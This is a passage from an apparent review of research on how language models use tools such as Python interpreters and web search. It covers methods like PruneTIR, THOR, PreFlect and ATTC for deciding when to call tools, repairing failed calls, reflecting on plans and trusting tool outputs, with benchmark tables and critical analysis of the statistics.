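They also compared the models' own decisions with the best choice in hindsight, mostly on questions that used web search. On one set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Taking the better result for each question, with or without search, gave 0.94. This overstates the value of good decisions because GPT-5.5's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model is right 85% of the time and a tool does nothing, the better of two independent attempts will still be right 97.75% of the time.

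Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model needed a tool, and used the predictions to control when it called one. On GSM-Hard, this cut Gemma 3 27B's calls from 94% of problems to 29% and raised its accuracy from 56% to 59%. For GPT-OSS-120B, calls fell from 31% to 27% and accuracy rose from 65% to 67%.

With Mistral Small 3.1, the same approach increased calls from 5% of problems to 43%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Predicting only whether the model needs a tool misses cases where it uses the tool badly. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to predict utility, but these brought only small improvements. Predicting utility means estimating, before the call, both what the tool will return and how the model will use it. With a calculator, the main uncertainty is about the model, since the tool correctly evaluates whatever expression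 the model writes.

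## Calls that fail, and how long a model can repair them

Even a worthwhile call can fail, and a loop lets the model try to repair it. In *PruneTIR*, Zhang and colleagues studied how many corrections are worth allowing and whether the failed programs should stay in the model's context afterwards. They first counted the calls that returned an error message when Qwen3-8B attempted AIME 2024 with a Python interpreter and up to 50 turns.

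| | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous calls per attempt, mean | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| Erroneous calls per attempt, median | 1 | 4 |
| Share of an attempt's calls that failed, mean | 41.8% | 60.2% |
| Share of an attempt's calls that failed, median | 25% | 100% |

A few very long attempts raise the averages. At least one attempt in twenty made the full 50 calls, and these attempts account for about a third of all calls. In one attempt at a problem about a sphere resting on a torus, the model used an undefined variable and kept trying until its turns ran out, without giving an answer. In another, it hit repeated errors while counting the intersections of two graphs. It cited the time it had already spent, assumed from the symmetry of the functions that there were 16 intersections, and stopped, although the correct answer is 385.

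These counts don't establish that errors cause wrong answers. Hard problems need more complicated programs, which fail more often, and the model is also more likely to get the mathematics of a hard problem wrong. An attempt that uses all its turns on repairs never gives an answer, so the attempts with the longest runs of errors are automatically counted as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found that most successful repairs came within a few turns and that the number then fell sharply. They conclude that a model that hasn't fixed an error by then tends to be stuck. But the same pattern would appear if some errors were harder than others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. It has an 80% chance of fixing 90 of them on each try, and it can't fix the other 10. It fixes 72 errors on the first try, 14 on the second and 3 on the third. Its success rate on the remaining errors falls from 72% to 51%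 to 21%, even though its chance of fixing any given error stays the same.

Under either explanation, a long run of failures means the next try will probably fail too, which is reason enough to stop. Starting fresh helps if the failed attempts are hindering the model, but not if the model can't fix the error.

### Three rules, applied to one attempt

*PruneTIR* changes the harness without changing the model. A hypothetical attempt to add up all the divisors of 10! (3,628,800) illustrates its three rules.

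1. The model plans to use a library function and writes a program, but forgets to import the function. The call returns an error.
2. It imports the function from the wrong library and gets another error.
3. It corrects the import, and the program prints 15334088.

Under the delete-after-success approach, the harness removes the two failed programs, their error messages and the model's reasoning about them once the third call works. It keeps the original plan, followed directly by the working program and its output.

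If the third call also fails, the model has used both of the repair turns it gets after an error, so it starts over. The harness deletes everything from the original plan onward, and the model writes a new plan and program. Because generation is partly random, the new program might loop through the possible divisors and need no library.

**Calculating without the tool.** If the new program and both its repairs also fail, the model has been stuck for two rounds in a row. The harness then deletes the failures again and adds a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it will do the calculations manually for now. Since 10! = 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7, the sum of its divisors is 511 × 121 × 31 × 8, or 15,334,088.

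Deletion can go wrong if the model changes its approach during a repair. If the third program had used the formula instead of the library, the original plan would no longer explain it. The harness therefore compares each program with the previous one and, if they differ enough, keeps the reasoning behind the new one. Without this check, Qwen3-8B scored 2.9 points lower on AIME 2024.

### What the rules gained

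The table shows pass@1 in percent and the average number of calls per attempt, without and with the rules. The scores are averages over 32 runs.

| Model | Test set | Pass@1 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 62.1 → 72.7 | 7.7 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 51.9 → 60.9 | 7.7 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | BeyondAIME | 31.0 → 35.4 | 6.4 → 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 71.7 → 76.0 | 4.4 → 3.7 |
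| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 60.4 → 66.4 | 4.0 → 4.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeyondAIME | 38.1 → 41.0 | 3.1 → 2.6 |
| ReTool-32B | BeyondAIME | 31.4 → 32.6 | 6.5 → 7.3 |

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B gained 10.6 points and made 45.5% fewer calls. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-diamond, it rose from 47.1% to 50.0% and made about half as many calls. ReTool-32B also gained 2.7 and 7.4 points on the two AIME sets, but its baselines there are ReTool's published scores, so the gains may partly reflect a different test setup.

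The number of calls rose in two cases, for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025 and ReTool-32B on BeyondAIME. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed limit of two repair turns. A model that needs a third turn to fix an error has to start again instead.

They then added the rules one at a time for Qwen3-8B.

| Rules in use | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Calls, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 51.9 | 31.0 | 7.7 |
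| Delete after success | 64.5 | 52.9 | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| The above, plus restart | 69.6 | 58.8 | 35.5 | 4.9 |
| The above, plus stop using the tool | 72.7 | 60.9 | 35.4 | 4.2 |

Restarting gave the largest gain, 3.6 to 5.9 points, and removed most of the surplus calls. Giving up on the tool added 2 to 3 points on the AIME sets but nothing on BeyondAIME, where manual calculation is probably less reliable. Deleting failures after a success added only 0.9 to 2.4 points. With 960 attempts per AIME set, the standard error of a difference could be as high as 2.2 points, so this gain could be due to chance, though scores rose on all three sets.

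The rules reduce the text the model reads but increase the text it writes. For Qwen3-8B, average output per problem, including deleted text, rose about 38%, from 12,200 to 16,800 tokens. The higher average exceeds the 16,000-token limit in the settings, so that limit can't have counted deleted text. If the limit applied to a whole attempt in the baseline, the rules also let the model write more, which could explain some of the gain.

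To account for this extra computation, Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B three times on each problem without the rules and took the most common answer. This scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, 56.7% on AIME 2025 and 35.0% on BeyondAIME. With the rules, the model scored about the same on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025, using less than half as many tokens.

The researchers set the limits on repair turns and on stuck rounds to two each, and their published tests of other values used Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. If they chose the limits from those tests, the 10.6-point gain is somewhat inflated. The 9.0-point gain on AIME 2025 is more reliable evidence. They also tried replacing the limits with a second copy of the model, which read the failed calls and predicted whether a repair was likely. It ended repair attempts too readily, and scores were 0.9 to 3.9 points lower than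 with the fixed limits.

Programming tests support restarting too, and they hold the number of attempts constant. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave models six attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They fitted the success of each repair to an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, t is the number of repairs and λ is the rate of decline. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their repair ability within two or three attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so its effectiveness halved about every 1.5 attempts. The curve has the same weakness as the counts of repaired errors, since the easy bugs are fixed first. The restart test is more informative. Clearing the conversation after effectiveness had fallen by 80%, without allowing any extra attempts, improved all nine models by 0.4 to 9.1 points.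 Most of these models were small and are now old.

### THOR rewrites the end of the failed step

*PruneTIR* lets the model see an error message at least until it succeeds or gets stuck, whereas *THOR* never shows the model the message. When a call fails in *THOR*, the harness cuts the program and the last 100 tokens of the reasoning before it (500 for thinking models), and the model writes both again, up to four times. *THOR* calls this self-correction, but the tool's feedback only triggers another sample.

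| Model | Average score, without → with correction | AIME 2024, without → with | Failed calls, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR-7B | 59.7 → 61.2 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 685 → 82 |
| THOR-Thinking-8B | 78.5 → 79.8 | 74.2 → 77.5 | 2,311 → 155 |

The average covers six mathematical test sets. The AIME gains look larger, but with four runs of 30 problems they amount to six and four more correct attempts out of 120. The total number of calls hardly changed, so the failure count probably excludes the programs that the harness replaced.

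Cutting visible failures by about 90% therefore raised the average score by less than two points. *THOR* reports that 72% of answers were correct when the code ran (3,950 of 5,499) and 30% when it failed (139 of 457), and concludes that a successful call strongly predicts a correct answer. If the failures caused the whole difference, fixing all of them would raise accuracy by about 3 points (41 points on the 8% of cases where code failed). But on the three largest test sets, self-correction raised each model's score by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Most of the correlation probably arises because harder problems lead to both failed code and wrong answers.

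Rewriting more of the step made little difference. THOR-7B scored 60.3% when it rewrote only the code, 61.2% when it also rewrote the end of its reasoning, and 60.4% when it replanned in full. With four runs, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

*PruneTIR* gained much more with Qwen3-8B than with THOR-Thinking-8B, which was trained from it, probably because more of Qwen3-8B's calls failed and needed repair. Before THOR's training, about 6.8 of Qwen3-8B's 7.7 calls per attempt on AIME 2024 returned errors, based on the averages for correct and wrong attempts. After the training, 18% of calls failed across the six sets.

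Training can also reduce the need for the rules. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of its own correct attempts, after the rules had deleted the failed calls from them. The model then scored 68.4% on AIME 2024 without the rules, making 2.6 calls per attempt. The researchers did not train a comparison model on unpruned attempts, so the gain may come from imitating correct solutions rather than from removing the failed calls.

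Error counts may matter less for stronger models. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) analysed 1,805 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on programming tasks. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71, but the models recovered from 95.0% of errors in successful runs and only 73.5% in failed ones. Part of that gap exists by definition, because a run usually fails when the model can't get past an error.

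### Whether failures should stay in view

Zhang and colleagues think that error messages help the next attempt, but that accumulated failures weaken later reasoning. Their own evidence for the second claim is the small gain from deleting failures after a success. Restarting can't isolate this effect because it changes the approach as well as the text in the model's context.

Other experiments isolate the effect better by adding failures to the model's history. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting failed actions and their error messages into Qwen3-8B's history in the text game ALFWorld lowered its success rate by about 6 points compared with matched runs whose history was unchanged. The tasks were the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

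In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in mathematics. They gave models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On ten of the harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.6% with no wrong solution shown to 30.6% with one and 20.6% with two. GPT-5's fell much less, from 88.8% to 88.1% and 86.3%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. On a number puzzle, their new answers still resembled the wrong one in structure. But these were complete wrong solutions, mostly from other models, and a crashed program with an error message may influence a model less.

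Some agent builders give the opposite advice. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends leaving failed actions in the record because a model that sees one is less likely to repeat it. Ji bases this on experience with the agent Manus and reports no experiment. Leaving the record unchanged also lets the server reuse its cache, and with one Claude model, cached input cost a tenth as much as new input.

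One test supports keeping errors in the agent's context. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that hiding past tool-call errors from a web-search agent raised its rate of failed page-opening calls from 18.6% to 22.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The agent probably lost feedback it still needed. *PruneTIR* deletes a failure only after the model has fixed it or run out of repair turns.

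Its recurrence figures suggest that this timing is fairly safe. After Qwen3-8B fixed a syntax error on AIME 2024, it made an average of 0.60 more without the rules and 0.13 more with them. For undefined names, the figures were 0.33 and 0.15. Part of the drop reflects fewer calls, but nothing suggests that the model repeated mistakes because it had forgotten them.

When a model repairs a failed program, seeing the program may do more harm than seeing the error message. Small models tend to repeat a failed call, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces this to the wording of the call itself rather than to the error message. If that holds for Python, a harness could delete the code and keep the error message, whereas a THOR-style rewrite loses both. But such feedback doesn't always help. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did better when they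 started over without seeing anything of the failure than when they repaired the failed program using its test results.

Deleting a failed call from the history is riskier when the call changed something before it failed. A script may change a stored list and then crash, and in a persistent interpreter the list stays changed. A stateless interpreter avoids this problem. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested mismatches between the history and the actual state in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. A record stating that a step had succeeded lowered success on the whole task from 45% to 28% when the step had not taken effect, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

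A fixed limit also treats all errors alike. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates three kinds: temporary faults, where the model should repeat the same call, errors it can fix by changing the call, and errors it can't fix. A misspelt variable is worth a second try, but a program that times out because it checks every case probably needs a new method straight away.

*PruneTIR* and *THOR* act only on error messages, so neither helps with the silent faults that cause most of ToRA's failures. Such faults are also harder for the model to notice. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested agents on malfunctioning tools and found that recovery rates were 37% lower when a tool returned plausible but corrupted output than when it returned an explicit error.

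## Training and prompting a model to reflect on its calls

*PruneTIR* handles failed calls by deleting them or making the model start again, but a model can also learn to work out for itself what went wrong. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write a short diagnosis after a failed call, followed by a corrected call. They built nearly all of their training data from errors, whereas ToRA excluded every trajectory with a tool error. Their tools book flights or look up recipes, and neither their tests nor the later tests of reflection described here measure performance in mathematics.

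### Breaking correct calls on purpose

The researchers started from correct records of multi-turn tasks and broke a call in each record in one of four ways:

- *Wrong order*: the record opens with a call to the tool that the task needs last, with no arguments.
- *Repeated call*: the same call appears twice.
- *Missing earlier call*: a call that the task needs is gone, and the next call goes out without its arguments. (The main text describes this as calling the wrong tool, but the published procedure deletes the call.)
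- *Wrong argument*: the tool is right, but an argument has the wrong type, an impossible value or an unknown name.

Another language model wrote an error message that the tool might return, then compared the broken call with the correct one and drafted a diagnosis. Two annotators spent 18 days editing the diagnoses. The repair was the original correct call. This produced about 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

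In one example, a user wants flights from New York to Miami for ten people, a hotel, and transport between the airport and the hotel. The model searches for flights and hotels, then tries to arrange the transport before it has booked anything. The tool returns an error because there is no confirmed hotel or arrival time. The diagnosis is that transport depends on the bookings, and the repair is to book the flight and hotel first. Because the premature call also produces an error, the model gets a clear signal to correct it.

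### What the reward checks

After each attempt, the reward compares the model's response with the reference. The diagnosis scores between 0 and 1 for how closely its meaning matches. The calls score 1 if every tool name and argument matches and 0 otherwise. A weighted average of these scores is then multiplied by a factor that falls when the response leaves out a part, adds one or makes the wrong number of calls. For example, if the two parts have equal weight and the diagnosis scores 0.8, the reward is 0.9 when the calls are right and 0.4 when one argument is wrong. If the reward is close to zero, the model instead gets a small reward based on overall similarity to the reference, so that it can still learn from near misses.

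The matching ignores the order of the calls. In the Miami example, a response that listed the transport before the bookings would match as well as one in the correct order. Su and colleagues write that the factor enforces the dependencies between calls, but its formula only checks the number of calls and whether any parts are missing or extra. Only the score for the diagnosis can train the model on order within a response.

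### More repairs, but not clearly fewer mistakes

The table shows percentages before and after training. The first three score columns come from the researchers' own test, which counts a failure as repaired if at least one try succeeds out of one, three or five. The last column comes from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a conversation passes only if every turn does.

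| Model | Repaired in one try | In three | In five | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 → 4.7 | 5.1 → 20.5 | 6.8 → 26.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 → 9.3 | 6.1 → 10.3 | 8.0 → 11.4 | 11.0 → 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.6 → 14.9 | 10.6 → 18.5 | 10.6 → 19.5 | 16.3 → 20.8 |

Training raised every score, but even the best trained model repaired only about one failure in seven on its first try. GPT-4o-mini repaired 6.1%. These low rates suggest that the test accepts only the reference repair. In one training example, the failed call checks the plants' water level without naming a location, and the reference repair replaces the check with watering and trimming. Adding the missing location would also fix the call, but it would not match the reference.

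Prompting helped much less than training. When Su and colleagues told the untrained Llama model to diagnose the failure before correcting it, its first-try repair rate rose from 0.7% to 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 3.2% and reinforcement learning to 4.7%. None of the comparisons included a model trained on the same repairs without the diagnoses, so the gain from training may come from practice at correcting calls rather than from reflection.

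The repair test also can't show whether a model makes fewer wrong calls, because each item begins with a failure. BFCL could show this because the model makes its own calls, but a higher pass rate can come from avoiding errors or from recovering from them. Two of its four groups of conversations are more informative because they withhold a function or a piece of information that the task needs, so the model has to recognise that it can't make the call yet. With a function missing, the three models gained 0.5 to 2 points, or one to four conversations out of 200. With information missing, they gained 0.5, 4.5 and 3.5 points. These results are some evidence that the models got better at holding back a call when an argument is unknown, and almost no evidence that they did when the right tool is absent.

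The researchers report that single-turn performance stayed competitive but give no single-turn scores. They also give no counts of redundant calls. The abstract reports a reduction in these calls, while one case study mentions a "negligible increase". The study therefore supports the claim that training improves repair, but does not establish whether the models made fewer wrong calls.

### Reflecting without breaking down the task

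More reflection isn't always useful. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*D-CORE*, 2026) sampled 20 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each BFCL question and classified each passage of reasoning as breaking down the task, reflecting, verifying or deducing. On multi-turn tasks, unlike on single-turn tasks or MATH, the model reflected a great deal and rarely broke the task down. They call this pattern *lazy reasoning* and count it when the reasoning exceeds 300 tokens and contains more than three reflections, which they detect by keywords.

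In one case, a user asks for a travel budget of 50,000 renminbi, but the budget tool takes only dollars. Qwen3-8B went back and forth, starting several sentences with "Wait" or "But", and worked out that it had to convert the money first. But it then issued both calls at once, before it had the converted amount, and put the words "exchanged_value" where the dollar amount belonged. After training, the model listed the two steps, made the conversion call, read the result of 7,142.86 and used it in the budget call.

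This reflection seems to have been useless rather than harmful. Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in exactly 10 of 20 attempts, so that question difficulty was the same for both groups. On MATH, most attempts were correct within a range of longer reasoning with more reflections. On multi-turn BFCL tasks, right and wrong attempts had about the same length and number of reflections.

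The researchers first broke the questions into subtasks themselves, using prompts. In one example, Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens on the whole question but 799 in total on its three subtasks, and its combined answer was correct. Writing the desired pattern directly into the model's reasoning cut its accuracy to nearly zero, so the researchers trained the model to follow the pattern instead. They gave Qwen3-8B each task with the correct calls and had it list the subtasks and reason through each one. They then joined these pieces into complete solutions and fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of them.

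This reduced reflection and made the model's attempts so uniform that many groups had identical rewards within them, which leaves GRPO no signal to learn from. Xu and colleagues changed GRPO so that, when the advantages are zero, each token gets a bonus that grows with the model's uncertainty there. Uncertain tokens include words such as "but" and "perhaps", which often begin a reflection.

The table gives scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench and covers a shop and an airline. The last column gives scores on questions that no available tool suits, where the model should not make a call.

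| Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench, shop | τ-bench, airline | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 34.7 | 23.2 | 79.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.8 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 85.9 |
| Decomposition examples | 57.5 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 89.7 |
| Examples, then ordinary GRPO | 67.4 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 84.5 |
| Examples, then a small reflection bonus | 63.8 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 89.4 |
| Examples, then a large reflection bonus | 62.1 | 47.9 | 39.6 | 84.4 |

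The last column is the most direct evidence in these studies that training reduced inappropriate calls. The failure rate fell from 20.9% to 10.3% after the model learned from the decomposition examples. The paper's two tables swap the labels for this category, in which no tool fits, and its counterpart, in which one does. The counterpart has only 18 questions in BFCL, and only one of the two columns has scores that are possible with 18 questions, so the other is almost certainly the category with no suitable tool. The gain may not come from decomposition, because the training examples included questions of this type with an explanation of why there was nothing to break down, and reinforcement learning alone also raised the score.

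Decomposition examples added 24.5 points on multi-turn tasks, and ordinary GRPO added 9.9 more. Restoring some reflection then lowered the multi-turn score by 3.6 points but raised the τ-bench average by 2.4. The share of multi-turn errors attributed to lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%, but this measure counts long passages with many reflection words, and the decomposition examples taught the model to write fewer of them.

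The model can also break a task down too far. In one τ-bench case, a customer wanted to return two items from the same order. The model trained with ordinary GRPO made each item a separate subtask, so its call to the returns tool left out the second item. The model trained with the small reflection bonus grouped the items by order and included both. The model trained with the large bonus put three orders into one subtask, went back and forth in its reasoning about whether a single call could cover them, and got the case wrong.

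No control group was trained on the same tasks without decomposition, so part of the gain may come from 40,000 extra examples of tool use. The quality of the decomposition did affect the results. When Qwen3-8B had to break tasks down without seeing the correct calls or any examples, it succeeded 73.8% of the time. The model trained on the results scored 20.3% on τ-bench, below the untrained model's 29.0%. When Qwen3-8B saw both the correct calls and examples, the figures were 93.2% and 37.1%.

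### Checking a step before taking it

Both of these studies train the model. Prompting it to check a proposed action before taking it requires fewer resources. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single steps and on whole plans. In the step test, the model sees part of a task, including earlier tool results, and proposes the next step. In the plan test, it writes every call in advance. Neither test runs any tools, and a language model judges whether the proposal is correct.

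The reflection prompt can list six types of error: misunderstanding the goal, stopping too early or leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing a tool or a fact. Faulty logic includes premature calls, which need a result the model doesn't have yet. The model either criticised its own proposal or received criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote a final version. The table shows the average percentage of correct proposals for six open models.

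| Critic | Error types listed | Next steps | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.2 | 22.9 |
| The model itself | No | 63.3 | 26.3 |
| The model itself | Yes | 66.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 74.9 | 37.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 75.9 | 53.7 |

Self-criticism lowered accuracy on next steps, with or without a list of error types, and raised it on whole plans. Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to over-correction, in which the model replaces a sound step with a worse one. They report net changes in accuracy, which give only a minimum for the number of correct steps that became wrong. The published scores are consistent with 150 steps per model, or 900 across the six models, which first got 641 right. At least 45 of those 641 must have become wrong with the list, and at least 72 without it. InternVL3.5-30B fell the most, from 60.0% to 43.3% with the list, so at least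 25 of its 90 correct steps became wrong. The true numbers are higher if reflection also corrected any wrong steps.

Starting accuracy explains some of the contrast between steps and plans. Suppose reflection makes 20% of correct proposals wrong and corrects 20% of wrong ones. Accuracy on steps falls from 71.2% to 62.7%, because most proposals were already correct, while accuracy on plans rises from 22.9% to 33.7%. Reflection appears to hurt on steps and help on plans, even though the model is no better at telling good proposals from bad ones on plans than on steps.

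The critic may also have had an unfair advantage because its list of error types contains the same six types the judge uses to mark proposals. To check whether better marks led to better results, the researchers ran revised plans on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated set of apps, and 200 from τ²-bench. Across three models, the revised plans scored 3.4 to 5.5 points higher than the original plans on ToolSandbox and 0.03 to 0.07 higher in average reward on τ²-bench. However, unlike the model on its own, the critic in this test, Gemini 3 Pro, could see the reference solution or success criteria, though it was instructed not to reveal them.

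The results after reflection are also not broken down by error type. They show that a stronger critic made proposals more acceptable to the judge, but not whether tool misuse or premature calls became less common.

### Criticising the plan before acting

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied criticism in advance to agents that search the web and read files. They first had an agent attempt each practice question three times. Where some attempts succeeded and others failed, a language model compared them to find the planning mistakes behind the failures. Merging and pruning left three mistakes: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking sources too superficially.

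During a task, the agent writes a plan, and a reflector checks the plan against this list and revises it before the agent acts. If the plan stops working, the agent writes a new one, which the reflector checks in the same way. The researchers compared this with two earlier methods that they class as reflection after the fact. In *Reflexion*, the agent writes itself feedback on past failures, and in *Self-Refine*, it criticises and rewrites its own output. All versions had the same tools and a limit of 20 steps. The table shows the percentage each version solved of 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

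| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Self-Refine | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| PreFlect without the list of mistakes | 50.3 | not tested |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.5 | not tested |
| PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 |

The full method beat Reflexion by 8.5 points (14 tasks) with GPT-4.1 and by 6.7 points with Gemini. On 100 factual questions from SimpleQA, it answered 83 correctly with GPT-4.1, against 79 for Reflexion and 78 for Self-Refine. With Gemini, it tied with Self-Refine at 81. The full method cost about 18% more to run on GAIA than the agent without reflection.

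The ablations weaken the case for reflecting in advance. Without re-planning, which responds to trouble during the task, PreFlect solved only three more GAIA tasks than Reflexion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of PreFlect's lead therefore depended on combining criticism in advance with a reaction to failure.

One of the researchers' examples shows this pattern. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on failed searches and missing pages before making a new plan to retrieve an archived picture of the site. The reflector flagged that the webpage tool can't fetch images, so the revised plan read the text of the archived page instead, which led to the answer. The reflector prevented an unsuitable call, but only after repeated failures had prompted a new plan.

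Wang and colleagues report the errors that the reflector identified, but not how many unsuitable calls the agents made with and without it. The reflector flagged 74.4% of plans, and 32.8% of the errors it identified were unsuitable tool choices. Some of the flagged plans would probably have worked unchanged, since the agent without reflection solved 46% of the tasks. The higher GAIA score could therefore also come from checking answers more carefully, which the reflector recommended about twice as often as using a different tool.

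## Whether the model believes a correct tool result

A model can choose a suitable call, write working code and still get the problem wrong because it disregards the output. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point on the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's written reasoning reached 18, which is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis. Its program returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18.

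Xu and colleagues call this failure *Tool Ignored*. To measure how common it is, they had a language model judge more than 32,000 attempts at mathematical problems by models trained to use Python. The judge received the correct answer and a reference solution with each attempt, and marked whether the reasoning contradicted the program's output and, if so, which of the two the trained model followed.

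Between 40% and 60% of the wrong attempts contained a conflict, and in more than half of these the model kept its own reasoning. In the remaining conflicts, which make up less than 30% of the wrong attempts, the model followed the tool to a wrong answer, so the code was probably flawed. With a second prompt, the judge checked whether the output was correct. Each of four models failed to use a correct output in at least 15% of its wrong attempts on each of four test sets. This count includes attempts in which the model misread the output. Xu and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels against human ones.

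They conclude that the models tend to prefer their own reasoning, but wrong attempts alone can't establish that. Suppose a model meets 100 conflicts, with the tool right in 80 and its reasoning right in 20, and picks a side at random. On average, it would wrongly reject the tool 40 times and wrongly follow it 10 times, so 80% of its wrong answers would side with its own reasoning even though it had no preference. One of the models, SimpleTIR, also had a prompt saying it could choose whether to believe the code's output.

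The accuracy lost when a model doesn't use a correct tool result is worth recovering, whatever the cause. If a model gets 45% of problems wrong and has a correct tool result in 15% of those attempts, using that result would raise its accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

### Scoring the code, then adding a sentence

Xu and colleagues' remedy, ATTC (Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration), changes the harness and needs no training:

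1. The harness watches for the marker that follows a finished code block, pauses the model and extracts the code.
2. For each position in the code, it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token there.
3. It combines these probabilities into one confidence score, C.
4. If C is at least 0.96, it inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, expressing great confidence in the code and telling it to believe the result. If C is lower, the sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or changing the reasoning.
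5. The model continues from there.

The score is the geometric mean of the n probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The one-line program print(16 + (16/2 - 9)**2) gives the correct answer to the curve problem, 17, where 16 is the value of x² at the nearest point. Suppose the program has 13 tokens, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 12 tokens but only 0.60 to the first "16", because it is unsure of that value. Then C = (0.99¹² × 0.60)^(1/13), or about 0.953, and the harness inserts the sentence about rethinking even though the result is correct. If the probability of the first "16" were 0.70, C would be about 0.964, and the harness would instead insert the sentence telling the model to believe the result.

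Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly to avoid bias from the length of the code, but length still affects C. If the same doubtful value is in a 40-token program, with the other 39 tokens at 0.99, C rises to 0.978. One doubtful number can decide whether a program is right, but it lowers C less in a longer program.

### Gains in accuracy and tokens

The table shows averages over five mathematical test sets, without and with ATTC.

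| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| EffectiveTIR-7B | 55.5 → 61.2 | 1,275 → 1,210 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 → 61.3 | 2,835 → 2,579 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 → 69.2 | 2,185 → 1,970 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 → 64.7 | 2,058 → 1,837 |

Four other models gained 4.1 to 5.4 points. Token use fell by 5% to 11%, and the number of calls changed little except in models that tended to make many. ATTC also made Tool Ignored less common among the remaining wrong answers.

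The largest gain, ReTool-32B's rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, is doubtful. Its developers had reported 67.0% on that test without ATTC, so the baseline is probably too low. For each of the four 7-billion-parameter models, 39% to 66% of the average gain came from one test set, Minerva. SimpleTIR-7B rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on each of the other test sets.

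Xu and colleagues say that they averaged three runs, but their AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 scores for models that sample text at random look like single runs. Of these 24 scores, 23 correspond to a whole number of problems solved, which an average of three runs would do only about a third of the time. A gain of 3 points on either set therefore means little.

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment and used 0.96 for every model. Average accuracy on the five test sets was steady for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. It fell at much lower thresholds, where the model is always told to trust the code, and at much higher ones, where it is always told to rethink. Inserting either sentence every time therefore works less well than using the score to choose between them. A control that inserted the two sentences at random, in the same proportions, would have shown how much the score contributes.

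The use of one threshold for eight models is some evidence that it transfers, though all eight are Alibaba's Qwen models with further training. The researchers also varied the threshold on the same test sets they used for the main results. On AIME 2025, which was not among those sets, three 7-billion-parameter models gained 4.4 to 6.7 points, or four to six more correct attempts out of 90.

### Does low confidence reveal a premature call?

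ATTC assumes that a model writes code with less confidence when the reasoning before it was incomplete or flawed. If that is right, the confidence score could detect premature calls without anyone judging what reasoning was missing. As evidence, Xu and colleagues scored the reasoning before each call with a *process reward model*, which rates the individual steps of a solution. These ratings rose roughly in line with confidence in the code.

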